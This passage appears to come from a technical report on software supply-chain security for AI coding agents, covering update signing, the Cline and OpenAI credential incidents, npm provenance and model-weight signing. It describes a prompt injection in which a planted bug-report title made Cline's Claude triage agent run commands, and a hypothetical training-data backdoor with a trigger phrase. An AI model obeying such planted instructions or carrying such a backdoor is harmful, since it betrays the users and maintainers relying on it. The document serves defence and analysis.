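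The key and the binaries are on the same host, so an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. The difference between the top two rows may therefore be small in practice, except for people who already have the key. If the signing key is stolen, a Linux user has no other signature to check.

An attacker who controls the store can offer an old version without forging anything. The script reads the latest version number from a short file without checking a signature on it. If the attacker changes the number to 2.1.89, the script downloads the genuine manifest and binary for that old version, and the hashes match.

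Firefox rejects any update older than the installed version. Claude Code has a setting, minimumVersion, that prevents it from updating to anything below a specified version. A user or administrator can set it. Claude Code also sets it when someone switches from the newest releases to the slower channel and chooses to keep their current version. The other option is to accept a downgrade, so the updater evidently can install older versions when minimumVersion doesn't prevent it.

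The floor applies only to updates, so it doesn't stop an old copy from running. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) describes a stronger setting, requiredMinimumVersion, added in version 2.1.163. Administrators can use it to stop Claude Code from starting if it is too old, and users cannot override it. But the check is part of Claude Code itself, so versions before 2.1.163 don't have it and would presumably start anyway.

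### Other vendors' installers

NVIDIA uses a similar signed manifest for Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large groups of its chips. The Mac and Windows installers check the platform signatures automatically, and the Mac installer also checks Apple's notarisation. The Linux installer only compares hashes. NVIDIA's *Verify release artifacts* states that this installer "does not authenticate the checksum manifest" and gives Linux users a manual procedure.

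That procedure is stricter than Anthropic's. The commands examine the downloaded key in a temporary, empty keyring and stop unless it contains exactly one primary key with the expected fingerprint. gpg then checks the manifest against that key alone, so the two-key trick fails even if the user isn't paying attention. The key and the release come from GitHub, but NVIDIA publishes the fingerprint on its own site, so an intruder at GitHub could not also change the fingerprint.

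Some coding agents have weaker installers. JetBrains' install script for its agent Junie skips the hash check when the user asks for a specific version. Factory's script downloads the hash from the same server as the program, and if a Mac lacks the usual hashing tool, it prints a warning and skips the check.

Automatic signature checks can also reject genuine software. Coder, which makes tools for programming on remote computers, built a public key into its extension for the VS Code editor. The key expired, and Coder (2026) reports that signature checks then failed for everyone on the affected versions until a fix on 23 January 2026. People who couldn't update the extension could get it working by turning off signature verification. Mozilla's updater avoids this problem by ignoring expiry dates.

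### One key for two channels

Claude Code has two release channels. The latest channel gets every release immediately, while the stable channel is usually about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. Anthropic documents one signing key for both channels' repositories, so users have one fingerprint to compare and can change channels without approving a new key.

The week's delay gives people on the latest channel time to notice a bad release before it reaches stable users. But the delay is only a publishing schedule, so a thief who has the signing key and controls the download store can sign a malicious release and publish it to the stable channel immediately.

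Separate signing keys for the latest and stable channels would do less for Claude Code than they do for Firefox, whose Nightly version contains code that is not ready for release. Claude Code's stable versions are releases from the latest channel that have been out for a week. If an intruder slipped malicious code into a release and nobody noticed, Anthropic would sign it for the stable channel a week later, whichever key it used. A second key would help if a thief stole only the latest channel's key. Anthropic could reduce the risk of losing both keys by keeping the stable key offline, which would be practical because the stable channel needs new signatures less often.

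## Cline and OpenAI: release credentials shared between products

Cline, an open-source coding agent, has nightly and production release channels. In early 2026, the tokens in its nightly release job could also publish production versions, and on 17 February someone used one to publish a version that Cline had not made. Six weeks later, a build job with access to the certificate for four of OpenAI's Mac programs ran malicious code. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificate, but revoking it stopped old copies of all four programs from opening.

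### From a bug report to the release job

Cline's developers host its source code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. GitHub also runs automated jobs for them, such as building and publishing a release. On 21 December 2025 they added a job in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read and sorted each new report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan, found that someone filing a report could use its text to take control of this agent. As he explains in *Clinejection* (2026), the report's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the build machine. In his tests on a copy of the project, the agent followed the planted instructions every time. The agent was a confused deputy, because a person who had no permission to run commands on that machine could get the agent to run them.

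According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the sorting job could read the source code but not change it. Khan adds that the only secret it could access directly was an API key for Claude. But the sorting job shared a cache with the nightly release job. GitHub gives each project this cache to store downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could leave altered components in the cache, and the nightly release job, which held Cline's publishing tokens, would then load and run them.

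A token is a secret string that a program presents to a registry in place of a password, so anyone who copies a valid token can publish. The production release job did not load anything from the cache, so an attacker could not reach it through the cache. But the nightly job's tokens had the same permissions as the production job's, so the attacker did not need to reach the production job.

### Why nightly tokens could publish production versions

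Cline had four distribution channels. Its extension for the VS Code editor was on Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, another marketplace for VS Code extensions. Its command-line program was on npm, and its plugin for JetBrains' editors was on the JetBrains Marketplace.

The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie each token to a publisher, the account that owns a group of extensions, rather than to a single extension. Khan found that Cline published its nightly and production extensions from the same account, so a token for one could publish the other. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line program in the same package. A second, separately stored token for nightly releases would not have protected production releases, because the registries would still have accepted it for both.

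Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, and that this had "helped reduce exposure". But the approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and someone with a token can skip that process and upload directly to the registry. The nightly job held tokens for three registries, none of which kept the nightly and production channels apart as Firefox's updater does.

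Cline kept its JetBrains plugin in a separate repository (GitHub's term for a project's store of code) with its own publishing credentials. That repository had its own cache, so altered components from the sorting job could not get into the plugin's builds. The nightly job had no token for the JetBrains Marketplace, so an attacker who took it over could not use it to publish the plugin. The absence of fake JetBrains releases is weaker evidence that the separation protected the plugin, because nobody published fake extensions on the VS Code Marketplace or Open VSX either, even though an attacker could have obtained the tokens for both.

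### The wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried three more times to reach Cline, then published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, the company removed the sorting job and began rotating its credentials, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old. By then someone else had probably found the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering.

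Cline replaced the tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked its work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not include the exposed one.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline, and he forwarded the warning. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all its earlier tokens. It had also compared every release since 21 December with its source code, found nothing unauthorised, and concluded that users did not need to do anything. An audit of past releases can show that nobody has used a stolen token yet, but not whether the token still works, which Cline could have checked by trying the old one.

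At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Besides the version number, the only change was a line added to the package's settings file. The line was an install step, which npm runs automatically, to download OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The main program file was byte-identical to the one in version 2.2.3, so a user who compared only that file's hash with the previous release would have found a match. A manifest would have revealed the change only if it covered the settings file. Even a hash of the whole package would not have determined which version of OpenClaw the user got, because the added line requested whichever was newest.

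Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that a monitoring system at the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because an ordinary user account had published it instead of Cline's automated process. But StepSecurity could not withdraw the package. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. Version 2.3.0 had been live for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. At a steady rate, only about 120 of those would have come before StepSecurity flagged the release.

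Opinions differ on how much harm it did. OSV lists the severity as low, and Cline considers OpenClaw legitimate software that poses no security risk. Likhith is more worried, because OpenClaw can have access to the whole disk and runs a background service that survives a restart. But Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs points out that the added step did not install or start that service (The Hacker News, 2026). The single command the intruder added fits his account, so the actual harm was probably small. But the intruder could have used the same line to install anything. Khan had warned of far worse, because Cline was celebrating 5 million installs and many copies of its VS Code extension updated automatically.

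### What Apple checks

OpenAI's incident involved a signing key, and its effects depended on how macOS decides whether to open a program. A developer who distributes a Mac app outside Apple's App Store gets a Developer ID certificate from Apple and signs the app with the matching key. Apple must also notarise the app, which means it scans a copy for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a signed record called a ticket. The developer usually attaches the ticket to the app so a Mac can check it offline.

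Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* treats signing and notarisation as independent. Anyone in the chain of distribution may submit an app for notarisation, so a ticket doesn't show that the developer requested it. New malware that Apple's scan does not recognise can also get a ticket.

Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that applies these checks. Write a for the app, s for its signature, and c for the developer's certificate, which contains the public key pk. Under the default settings, the rule is roughly:

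The verifier accepts if Verify(pk, a, s) = 1, and Apple has issued both c and a ticket for a and revoked neither.

Apple can therefore block an app by revoking either its ticket or the developer's certificate. Revoking the ticket stops only that app, and Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* explains that Macs check for revoked tickets often, in the background. When Apple introduced notarisation in 2018, Twocanoes, a Mac software company, wrote that if a developer's signing key is exposed, Apple can revoke the tickets of unauthorised versions while genuine ones keep working. But Apple can't revoke a fake app's ticket until it knows about the app. Revoking the certificate also stops fakes that nobody has found yet, but it stops every genuine app signed with the same key too.

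### The Axios incident

On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and released a malicious version, 1.14.1. One of OpenAI's automated build jobs downloaded and ran it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this job was part of the process for signing Mac apps. It had access to the certificate and notarisation credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex coding app, the command-line program Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. The certificate is public, so the danger was exposure of the signing key that goes with it.

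OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate. Its reasons included when the code ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. Presumably the code finished before the job received the certificate, but OpenAI did not give the times, so outsiders cannot check this. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised, which was sensible because letting a thief sign malware in OpenAI's name would be much worse than replacing a safe certificate unnecessarily.

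In the first of two stages, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarisation of apps signed with the old certificate. Under the rule above, a new fake would then fail for lack of a ticket, while genuine apps kept their existing tickets. Cancelling OpenAI's own notarisation credentials would not have been enough, because someone else could have submitted the fake. OpenAI also reviewed every notarisation made with the exposed material and found nothing unexpected, so a thief was unlikely to have obtained a ticket before the block.

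OpenAI delayed the second stage, full revocation, until 8 May because once Apple revoked the certificate, macOS would also block genuine apps signed with it. OpenAI announced the plan on 10 April, which gave users four weeks to update, and promised to revoke sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

The delay left some risk, because a user could still override the warning and open a fake app that had no ticket. A fake Codex CLI downloaded with curl might have avoided the check, since curl doesn't normally mark its downloads. But a thief would also have needed a way to deliver the fake. The npm token let its holder publish through Cline's usual distribution channel, whereas OpenAI's certificate gave no access to OpenAI's download site or updater. So OpenAI warned users about installers in emails, advertisements and file-sharing links.

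Some copies of OpenAI's apps were not updated within the four weeks allowed. In May, heise's *Alleged malware* reported that macOS was refusing to open old copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, warning that they contained malware, and moving them to the trash. heise's editors saw this happen with Atlas. OpenAI had said that revocation might block new downloads and first launches. According to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, apps signed with a revoked certificate stop opening even if they are already installed. A rarely opened app might have had no chance to update itself before the deadline, and its owner had to download it again.

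### A second rotation in May

Five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced that it was replacing its certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware in another open-source library, TanStack, infected two employees' computers. The attackers used the employees' access to copy a limited number of credentials from internal source code repositories. Those repositories also contained signing keys for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI found no misuse of the keys but replaced them all, and it planned to revoke the Mac certificate on 12 June. OpenAI had used the certificate introduced after the Axios incident to sign Codex CLI from version 0.119.0 through version 0.130.0. No third rotation had been reported by early December 2026.

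OpenAI had separate keys for different operating systems, but someone who could read the affected repositories might have obtained several at once. Samuel and colleagues warned about this risk when keys are stored together. Keeping the keys in hardware would have prevented anyone from copying them out of a repository.

Only Mac users had to do anything. The likely reason iPhone users did not is that Apple signs every app in the App Store, so an iPhone does not depend on OpenAI's certificate to recognise an installed app. OpenAI could replace its key without affecting the copies already on people's phones.

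### The cost of revoking a credential

A thief who steals a credential can pass off anything that verifiers would accept under it. Revoking the credential makes verifiers reject all of that, including genuine software already in use that still depends on it. When more products share a credential, a thief can usually pass off more software and revocation usually affects more genuine software, so the credentials that most need revoking after a theft are also the most disruptive to revoke.

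| Credential | What a thief could do with it | What stops working when its owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's VS Code Marketplace or Open VSX token | Publish any of the publisher's extensions on that marketplace, nightly or production | Cline's own publishing jobs, until they get a new token |
| Cline's npm token | Publish any version of the command-line program | The same |
| OpenAI's Mac certificate and key | Sign any Mac program in OpenAI's name, though by default it also needs a ticket | Every copy of the four programs signed with that key |

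Tokens are much easier to revoke than certificates because a registry checks a token only when someone publishes. Installed versions don't depend on the token, so G(k) is empty, and Cline could have revoked all its tokens on 9 February without affecting any users. It failed to do so because it lost track of which token was which. Because the check happens only at publication, revoking a token also doesn't undo what a thief has already published. Cline had to release a clean version too, and anyone who had installed 2.3.0 had to remove OpenClaw separately. Revoking a certificate, by contrast, affects installed copies, both fake and genuine.

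As with Mozilla's two Mac certificates, splitting a credential can make revocation less disruptive without reducing the harm from a theft. Suppose OpenAI had a separate certificate for each of its four Mac programs, and each program had a million users. If someone stole only the Atlas certificate, revoking it would affect one million people instead of four million. But the thief could still use it to sign a fake copy of ChatGPT before it was revoked. To reduce that harm, Apple would have to let developers limit each certificate to one app and make macOS enforce the limit. And if one build job had access to all four certificates, OpenAI would have to replace all of them after an incident like the one with Axios.

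The danger from the theft of eMudhra's eight intermediate keys in October 2026 depended on which certificates each verifier accepted. According to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*, two of the keys could sign certificates for software developers, but Apple's systems had never trusted eMudhra for that purpose, so those two keys could not be used against them. Revocation also had to reach every verifier. On 19 October, Apple began automatically blocking the certificates for the other six keys, which could sign certificates for websites. Some command-line tools on the Mac, including curl, used a separate list of trusted roots and could still accept the blocked certificates until a later software update.

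### What Cline and OpenAI changed

Cline removed the AI sorting jobs and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands. When Cline rotates a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. It has given up long-lived npm tokens and now publishes only from GitHub's build service, with a provenance attestation for each version. Plate recommends that package maintainers who make this change also turn off publishing with traditional tokens, since a thief could otherwise still publish with a leftover token.

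Khan also recommended a separate npm package for nightly versions, with a token that works only for that package, and a separate publisher account for nightly extensions. An attacker who took over the nightly job could then harm nightly users but could not publish to everyone else. Cline has not announced this separation. Removing the shared cache closes the route that Khan found, but an attacker who gets into the nightly job another way could still use any marketplace token there to publish production extensions, unless Cline has separated the accounts.

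OpenAI traced the Axios incident to two configuration faults in its build job. The job identified a component by a floating tag, a label that the component's maintainers can move to new code, instead of by a hash that fixes the exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore versions released within a chosen number of days. Likhith writes that people detect most attacks of this kind within 24 hours, and StepSecurity's check uses a two-day wait by default. Even a one-day wait would have prevented a computer from installing Cline 2.3.0. The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

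After the Axios incident, OpenAI began adding minimum release ages for packages across the company, along with stronger protection for credentials in its build systems and software to check where new packages come from. The rollout was phased, and the two employees' computers infected in May did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The signing keys were still in repositories that those employees' accounts could reach.

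### The upkeep of separate credentials

A team must store and renew each extra credential, and find and revoke it after a theft. Cline had only three publishing tokens to replace and still failed to revoke its npm token correctly. Using separate tokens for nightly and production versions would have doubled the number of tokens, but after a theft from the nightly job, Cline would have had to replace only the nightly ones.

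Platform rules can also limit how many separate signing keys a maker can use. Apple allows a developer account up to five Developer ID certificates for signing apps. If OpenAI used one for each of its four Mac programs, it would have one left. If an old certificate counts towards the limit until Apple revokes it, OpenAI could replace only one at a time while giving users a month to update.

Renewals are also becoming more frequent. The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, reported in October 2026 that Apple's new developer certificates last only one year, so four certificates would mean four renewals a year. Alban Martin (2026), in *Apple prévient les développeurs*, reports that some existing Mac certificates will expire in 2027 and that developers need to prepare before February. An expired certificate is much less disruptive than a revoked one, because apps signed while it was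 valid keep working. But installer packages stop running when their signing certificate expires, so a developer with one-year certificates has to re-sign even an unchanged installer every year.

Customers have to do some of the work of replacing a certificate. On 23 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) began replacing the certificate it uses to sign packages on NuGet, a registry for .NET programmers, and told customers who check the certificate's fingerprint to add the new one as soon as possible. When OpenAI rotated its certificate, it advised companies that allow only approved programs on their Macs to update any rule that checked the fingerprint. Rules that instead checked OpenAI's Team ID, the identifier Apple assigns to a developer account, did not need to change, because the ID stayed the same. But until Apple revoked the old certificate, those rules would also have matched a fake program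 signed with the old key.

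## npm provenance: linking a package to its source and build

After its npm token was stolen, Cline switched to trusted publishing, in which npm recognises a project's build job, so the project stores no token. The job can also sign a provenance attestation with a key that it creates for one release and then discards. GitHub, which owns npm, announced the general release of trusted publishing in July 2025 in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*.

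### Publishing without a stored key

Suppose Alder publishes its purchasing agent on npm as a package called @alder/clerk. A maintainer opens the package's settings and enters the name of its repository and of the workflow that may publish it, release.yml. A workflow is a file that lists the steps of an automated job. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describe how the job then gets its signature, and Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains how it gets permission to upload. A release goes roughly like this:

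1. The job builds the package on a machine at GitHub and asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short signed statement in OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard format in which one service tells another who someone is. It names the repository, the workflow and the commit, which is a saved version of the source code.
2. The job generates a key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a signature to show that it has the matching signing key.
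3. Fulcio checks the token against GitHub's public keys and issues a certificate connecting the new public key with the workflow. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The job signs a statement that names the package's hash, the commit and the workflow. It then discards the signing key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and certificate and returns a proof that it has done so.
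6. The job shows npm a second identity token, addressed to npm. If it matches the maintainer's settings, npm gives the job a short-lived credential for uploading the package.

The identity token contains most of what a user would want to know, but the registry can't publish it, because anyone who copied it could pose as the workflow until it expired. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes this problem at PyPI, Python's main package registry, which uses the same method. Fulcio solves it by putting the facts into a public certificate.

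The certificate has expired by the time a user installs Clerk, so the user's program checks that it was valid at the time of signing. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes from t₀, so the signing time t must satisfy t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₀ + 10 minutes. Rekor signs a timestamp as evidence of t. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a newer version in which a separate service signs the timestamp. Someone who obtained the discarded key an hour later could not get a genuine timestamp from those 10 minutes, so Alder would not need to revoke anything.

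Rekor is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter them unnoticed. It hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. Rekor signs this top hash. To prove that the log contains an entry, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the top hash. For a log of n entries, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

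Alder can also use the log to discover signatures made in its name without its knowledge, provided that someone checks it. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go undetected if no outsider monitors the logs. A dishonest operator might also show different logs to different people. When it announced Rekor v2, Sigstore promised to add witnesses, outside parties who confirm that existing log entries have not been changed or removed.

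Sigstore calls this "keyless" signing, though GitHub, Fulcio and Rekor still hold long-lived keys. Verifiers get the public keys for Fulcio and Rekor through Sigstore's root of trust, which uses The Update Framework and has five keyholders from different companies and universities. Alder no longer has to protect a signing key, but its users depend on these organisations to keep their own keys safe.

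### What the build signs

The statement in step 4 uses in-toto, a format for signed claims about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines an outer layer with a subject, which identifies the files, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. For provenance, the predicate follows a standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Here are the main fields for an invented release of Clerk, with shortened hashes and without the web addresses that a real statement would contain:

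| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| _type | in-toto statement, version 1 | The format of the outer layer |
| subject: name | @alder/clerk 3.2.0 | The package and its version |
| subject: digest | SHA-512: 7be1…c04a | The hash of the package file |
| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The kind of claims that follow |
| buildType | GitHub workflow | How to interpret the build's settings |
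| externalParameters | Repository alder/clerk, workflow release.yml, branch main | What the project asked the builder to run |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 4d2a…91f7 | The source code that the build fetched |
| builder.id | GitHub-hosted machine | The platform that ran the build |

The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort to list them, even at its highest build level. A statement can include the commit but omit hundreds of packages that the build downloaded. If the build used the malicious version of Axios, the statement might not show it.

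To verify Clerk, a program checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, traces the certificate to Sigstore's root, and checks the timestamp and Rekor's proof. It then hashes the package and compares the result with the subject's digest. Finally, it compares the repository and workflow with the ones the user expects. SLSA recommends rejecting any external parameter the verifier does not recognise.

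The last comparison is easy to leave out. An attacker can publish a package called @a1der/clerk, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, from their own repository, and the provenance will be valid. The user has to learn the right repository from a source the attacker does not control, as when checking Anthropic's fingerprint.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA's *Build* grades build platforms by how hard it is to falsify their provenance:

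| Level | Requirement | What it adds | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Any tampering |
| L1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Anyone who writes a false statement |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Detects changes to the package after the build | Malicious code running inside the build |
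| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Protects against tampering during the build | A compromised platform, or malicious source code |

npm's built-in provenance meets L2. It therefore stops someone who replaces the package on its way to the user, or who uploads an impostor and tries to pass it off as the work of alder/clerk. In May 2026, an attacker got around it by running code inside a genuine release job.

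### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The malware that infected two OpenAI employees' computers came from an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The attacker got in through a shared cache, as in the Cline attack. traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of Tanner Linsley's account for TanStack, gives the sequence of events.

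On the morning of 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a copy of the repository. A TanStack job automatically ran the proposed code to measure its effect on package size. TanStack had tried to give this job read-only permissions, but those permissions do not govern the cache, where the code left altered components. The attacker then withdrew the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. That job loaded the altered components, which copied an identity token from the memory of GitHub's controlling program and uploaded malicious packages directly to npm.

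The release job's tests had failed, so it skipped its own publishing step. Both runs that published malware ended as failures. Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the attacker broke the tests, because otherwise the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attestations on the malicious packages named the right repository, workflow and branch. A user who had checked all three would have accepted the packages. But TanStack's source code did not contain the malware, so nobody could have built the packages from it alone. L2 allows code inside the build to supply the hash of the finished package. The attestations therefore showed that someone with the release job's identity had vouched for the packages, but not that the job had built them from the commit.

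The attack also disproved the claim in npm's documentation that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". Malware inside the job needs the token for only a few seconds, so a short lifetime does little to stop it.

Several reports said that the packages had L3 provenance. SLSA replies that the build platform never met L3, which requires that one build cannot poison another's cache and that build steps cannot reach the signing identity. SLSA has an interest in that answer, because a failure at L3 would look worse for its standard, but the published rules support it. A project on GitHub can reach L3 by having a shared workflow do the build, but the project's users must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

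L3 would not have helped in a second case. According to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, an attacker took over a GitHub account on 1 June 2026, added commits to a Red Hat project and started its normal release process. This produced 32 packages with credential-stealing malware and valid attestations. If that account, from a company blog, is right, the attestations may have been entirely true, since the packages did come from those malicious commits through that workflow.

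A verifier can also ask for evidence about the commit. SLSA's Source Track, part of version 1.2, covers statements about whether a project's branch protections were active and who reviewed a change. The author name on a commit is poor evidence because Git, the version-control program, records whatever name it is given. TanStack's attacker named "claude" as the malicious commit's author, with an invented email address.

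### Who checks the attestation

An outside researcher reported the TanStack malware about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared, and provenance checks played no part in the discovery. Most people who installed the packages would not have checked provenance. npm's website displays a mark on packages that have it, but the installer does not require it, and users have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to check it. npm's *Generating provenance statements* shows the command's output for a project with 1,267 packages. All of them have registry signatures, which confirm only that a package matches the copy npm distributes, and 74 have attestations.

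PyPI checks attestations when a maintainer uploads a file and rejects any it cannot verify. PyPI (2024) adopted this rule after finding that neither it nor its users could verify many of its older signatures. But users then rely on PyPI's check. Python projects can record each package's expected publisher in a lock file, which lists the exact versions to install. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, the installers pip and uv do not compare those entries with the attestations before installing, so a person has to notice when a publisher changes or disappears.

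pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can enforce a rule during installation. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones had. If a project normally uses trusted publishing, this stops a thief who uploads a version with a leftover token. It would not have stopped the TanStack packages, whose evidence was as strong as ever. pnpm's default one-day wait for new versions would have been more useful there.

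Provenance is most common among new releases by active projects. PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing, and 17% of the year's 3.9 million new files, or roughly 660,000, included an attestation. The share of packages with attestations is much lower, because many packages have had no recent release. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest version of each package in four registries, including npm and PyPI, and found attestations for 2.0% to 6.6% of them, depending on the registry. Provenance is only somewhat more common among popular packages. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), one developer's count from April, found it on six.

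This was partly because trusted publishing did not suit every project. GitHub extended it to CircleCI, another build service (*npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI*, 2026), and estimated that it was then available to a large majority of npm publishers. Until September 2026, a package could have only one trusted publisher, so some projects kept a long-lived token for releases that their chosen workflow did not handle. GitHub then removed that limit (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

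A project can now use one workflow for stable versions and another for nightly ones. This separates them less strongly than Firefox's separate keys do, unless something also prevents the nightly workflow from publishing a stable version. Because the provenance identifies the workflow, a user could enforce the split by rejecting any stable version that came from nightly.yml.

Linsley complained that nobody has to approve each release, so any code that runs in the workflow can publish. Staged publishing addresses this by holding an uploaded package until a maintainer approves it, and npm now allows approval only after a malware scan. The maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong, though in TanStack's case an unexpected batch of 42 packages from a failed job would have been a strong sign.

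Attestations are also useful after an attack. When someone compromised the PyPI package of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, investigators could trace what happened because the project used trusted publishing and attestations, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

### Rebuilding the package

Someone who doubts a provenance statement can repeat the build. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions, with the same source code and tools, gets an identical file. Suppose Alder, a university and a rival company each build Clerk 3.2.0 from commit 4d2a…91f7. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the hashes they get, and H is the hash of the package on npm, they look for:

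h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = H

An attacker who controls only Alder's build cannot make the three hashes match for a malicious package, because the other two builds will produce a different hash. According to SLSA, a rebuilder using its own machines would not have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache, so it would have produced a different file. As with signing keys, this assumes that the parties are independent, which they are not if they all rent machines from the same company.

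Harmless differences between builds often make the hashes differ. If a package records when it was built, for example, two builds started a minute apart won't match. *No Snake Oil* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and names such timestamps as the main reason PyPI packages failed to match. A study of more than 700,000 packages for Nix, a package manager that describes each build environment in detail, found that most were reproducible. Developers can replace the timestamp with a fixed date. Rebuilders can also remove known differences before comparing, but they must then ensure that malware can't hide in what they remove.

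Many packages can't get this far, because nobody can find their source code. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found no valid repository address for between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

A match shows that the package corresponds to its source, so it would not have exposed the malware in the Red Hat case, which was in the source. Rebuilding can also miss a malicious dependency, because all three rebuilders will produce the same bad package if they download the same bad version of a library.

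### Signing model weights

An AI agent's program may determine only a small part of its behaviour, with most of the rest determined by the model's weights, which can fill dozens of files. The Open Source Security Foundation, which also backs Sigstore, has published a specification for signing model files. The signer hashes every file in the model's folder, including settings and vocabulary, and lists the hashes in an in-toto statement. One signature covers the whole list, as with Claude Code's manifest. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary key pair or a company certificate, and stores the signature in a separate file so signing does not change the model.

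Signing the whole folder protects against an attacker who changes only a settings file or a script that loads the weights. The signature also stays with the model when other sites copy it. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) lists mirrors of Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, among the places where people may get files that did not come directly from the original host.

NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue this way since 2025. Other model hubs have concentrated on looking for dangerous files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and leaked secrets, and that TensorFlow Hub documented no specific security measures. A scan may find code that attacks the user's computer but, unlike a signature, it would not reveal that someone had replaced one harmless-looking set of weights with another.

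Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes a model's weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever fine-tunes the model can sign a new statement that names the original's hash, but users have to take the connection on trust. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers have also found ways to work out a model's ancestry from the weights themselves.

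A signature on a weight file shows who signed it, but not how the weights were trained. Suppose someone slips 200 documents into Clerk's training data, and these teach the model to order from a particular mill whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. Alder trains the model without noticing and signs the weights. Every user's check passes because the weights are the ones Alder published.

To link the weights to their origin, Alder would need a provenance statement for the training run. The statement would have to list the hashes of the training data, code, settings, any earlier model and the finished weights. The platform that ran the training would have to sign it and keep the signing key away from the training code, for the same reason that L3 requires this for software.

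Rebuilding is a much weaker check for large models, because a second training run could cost as much as the first and might not produce identical weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps.

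Cryptographers have proposed a way to avoid the second run. The developer would produce a mathematical proof that a stated training process led to these weights, and others could check the proof without seeing the private data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists several such schemes. The proof would not reveal the 200 planted documents, because they would be part of the data that Alder had truthfully committed to. Someone would still have to find them by examining the data or testing the model.

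## A hardware keystore for an agent that signs

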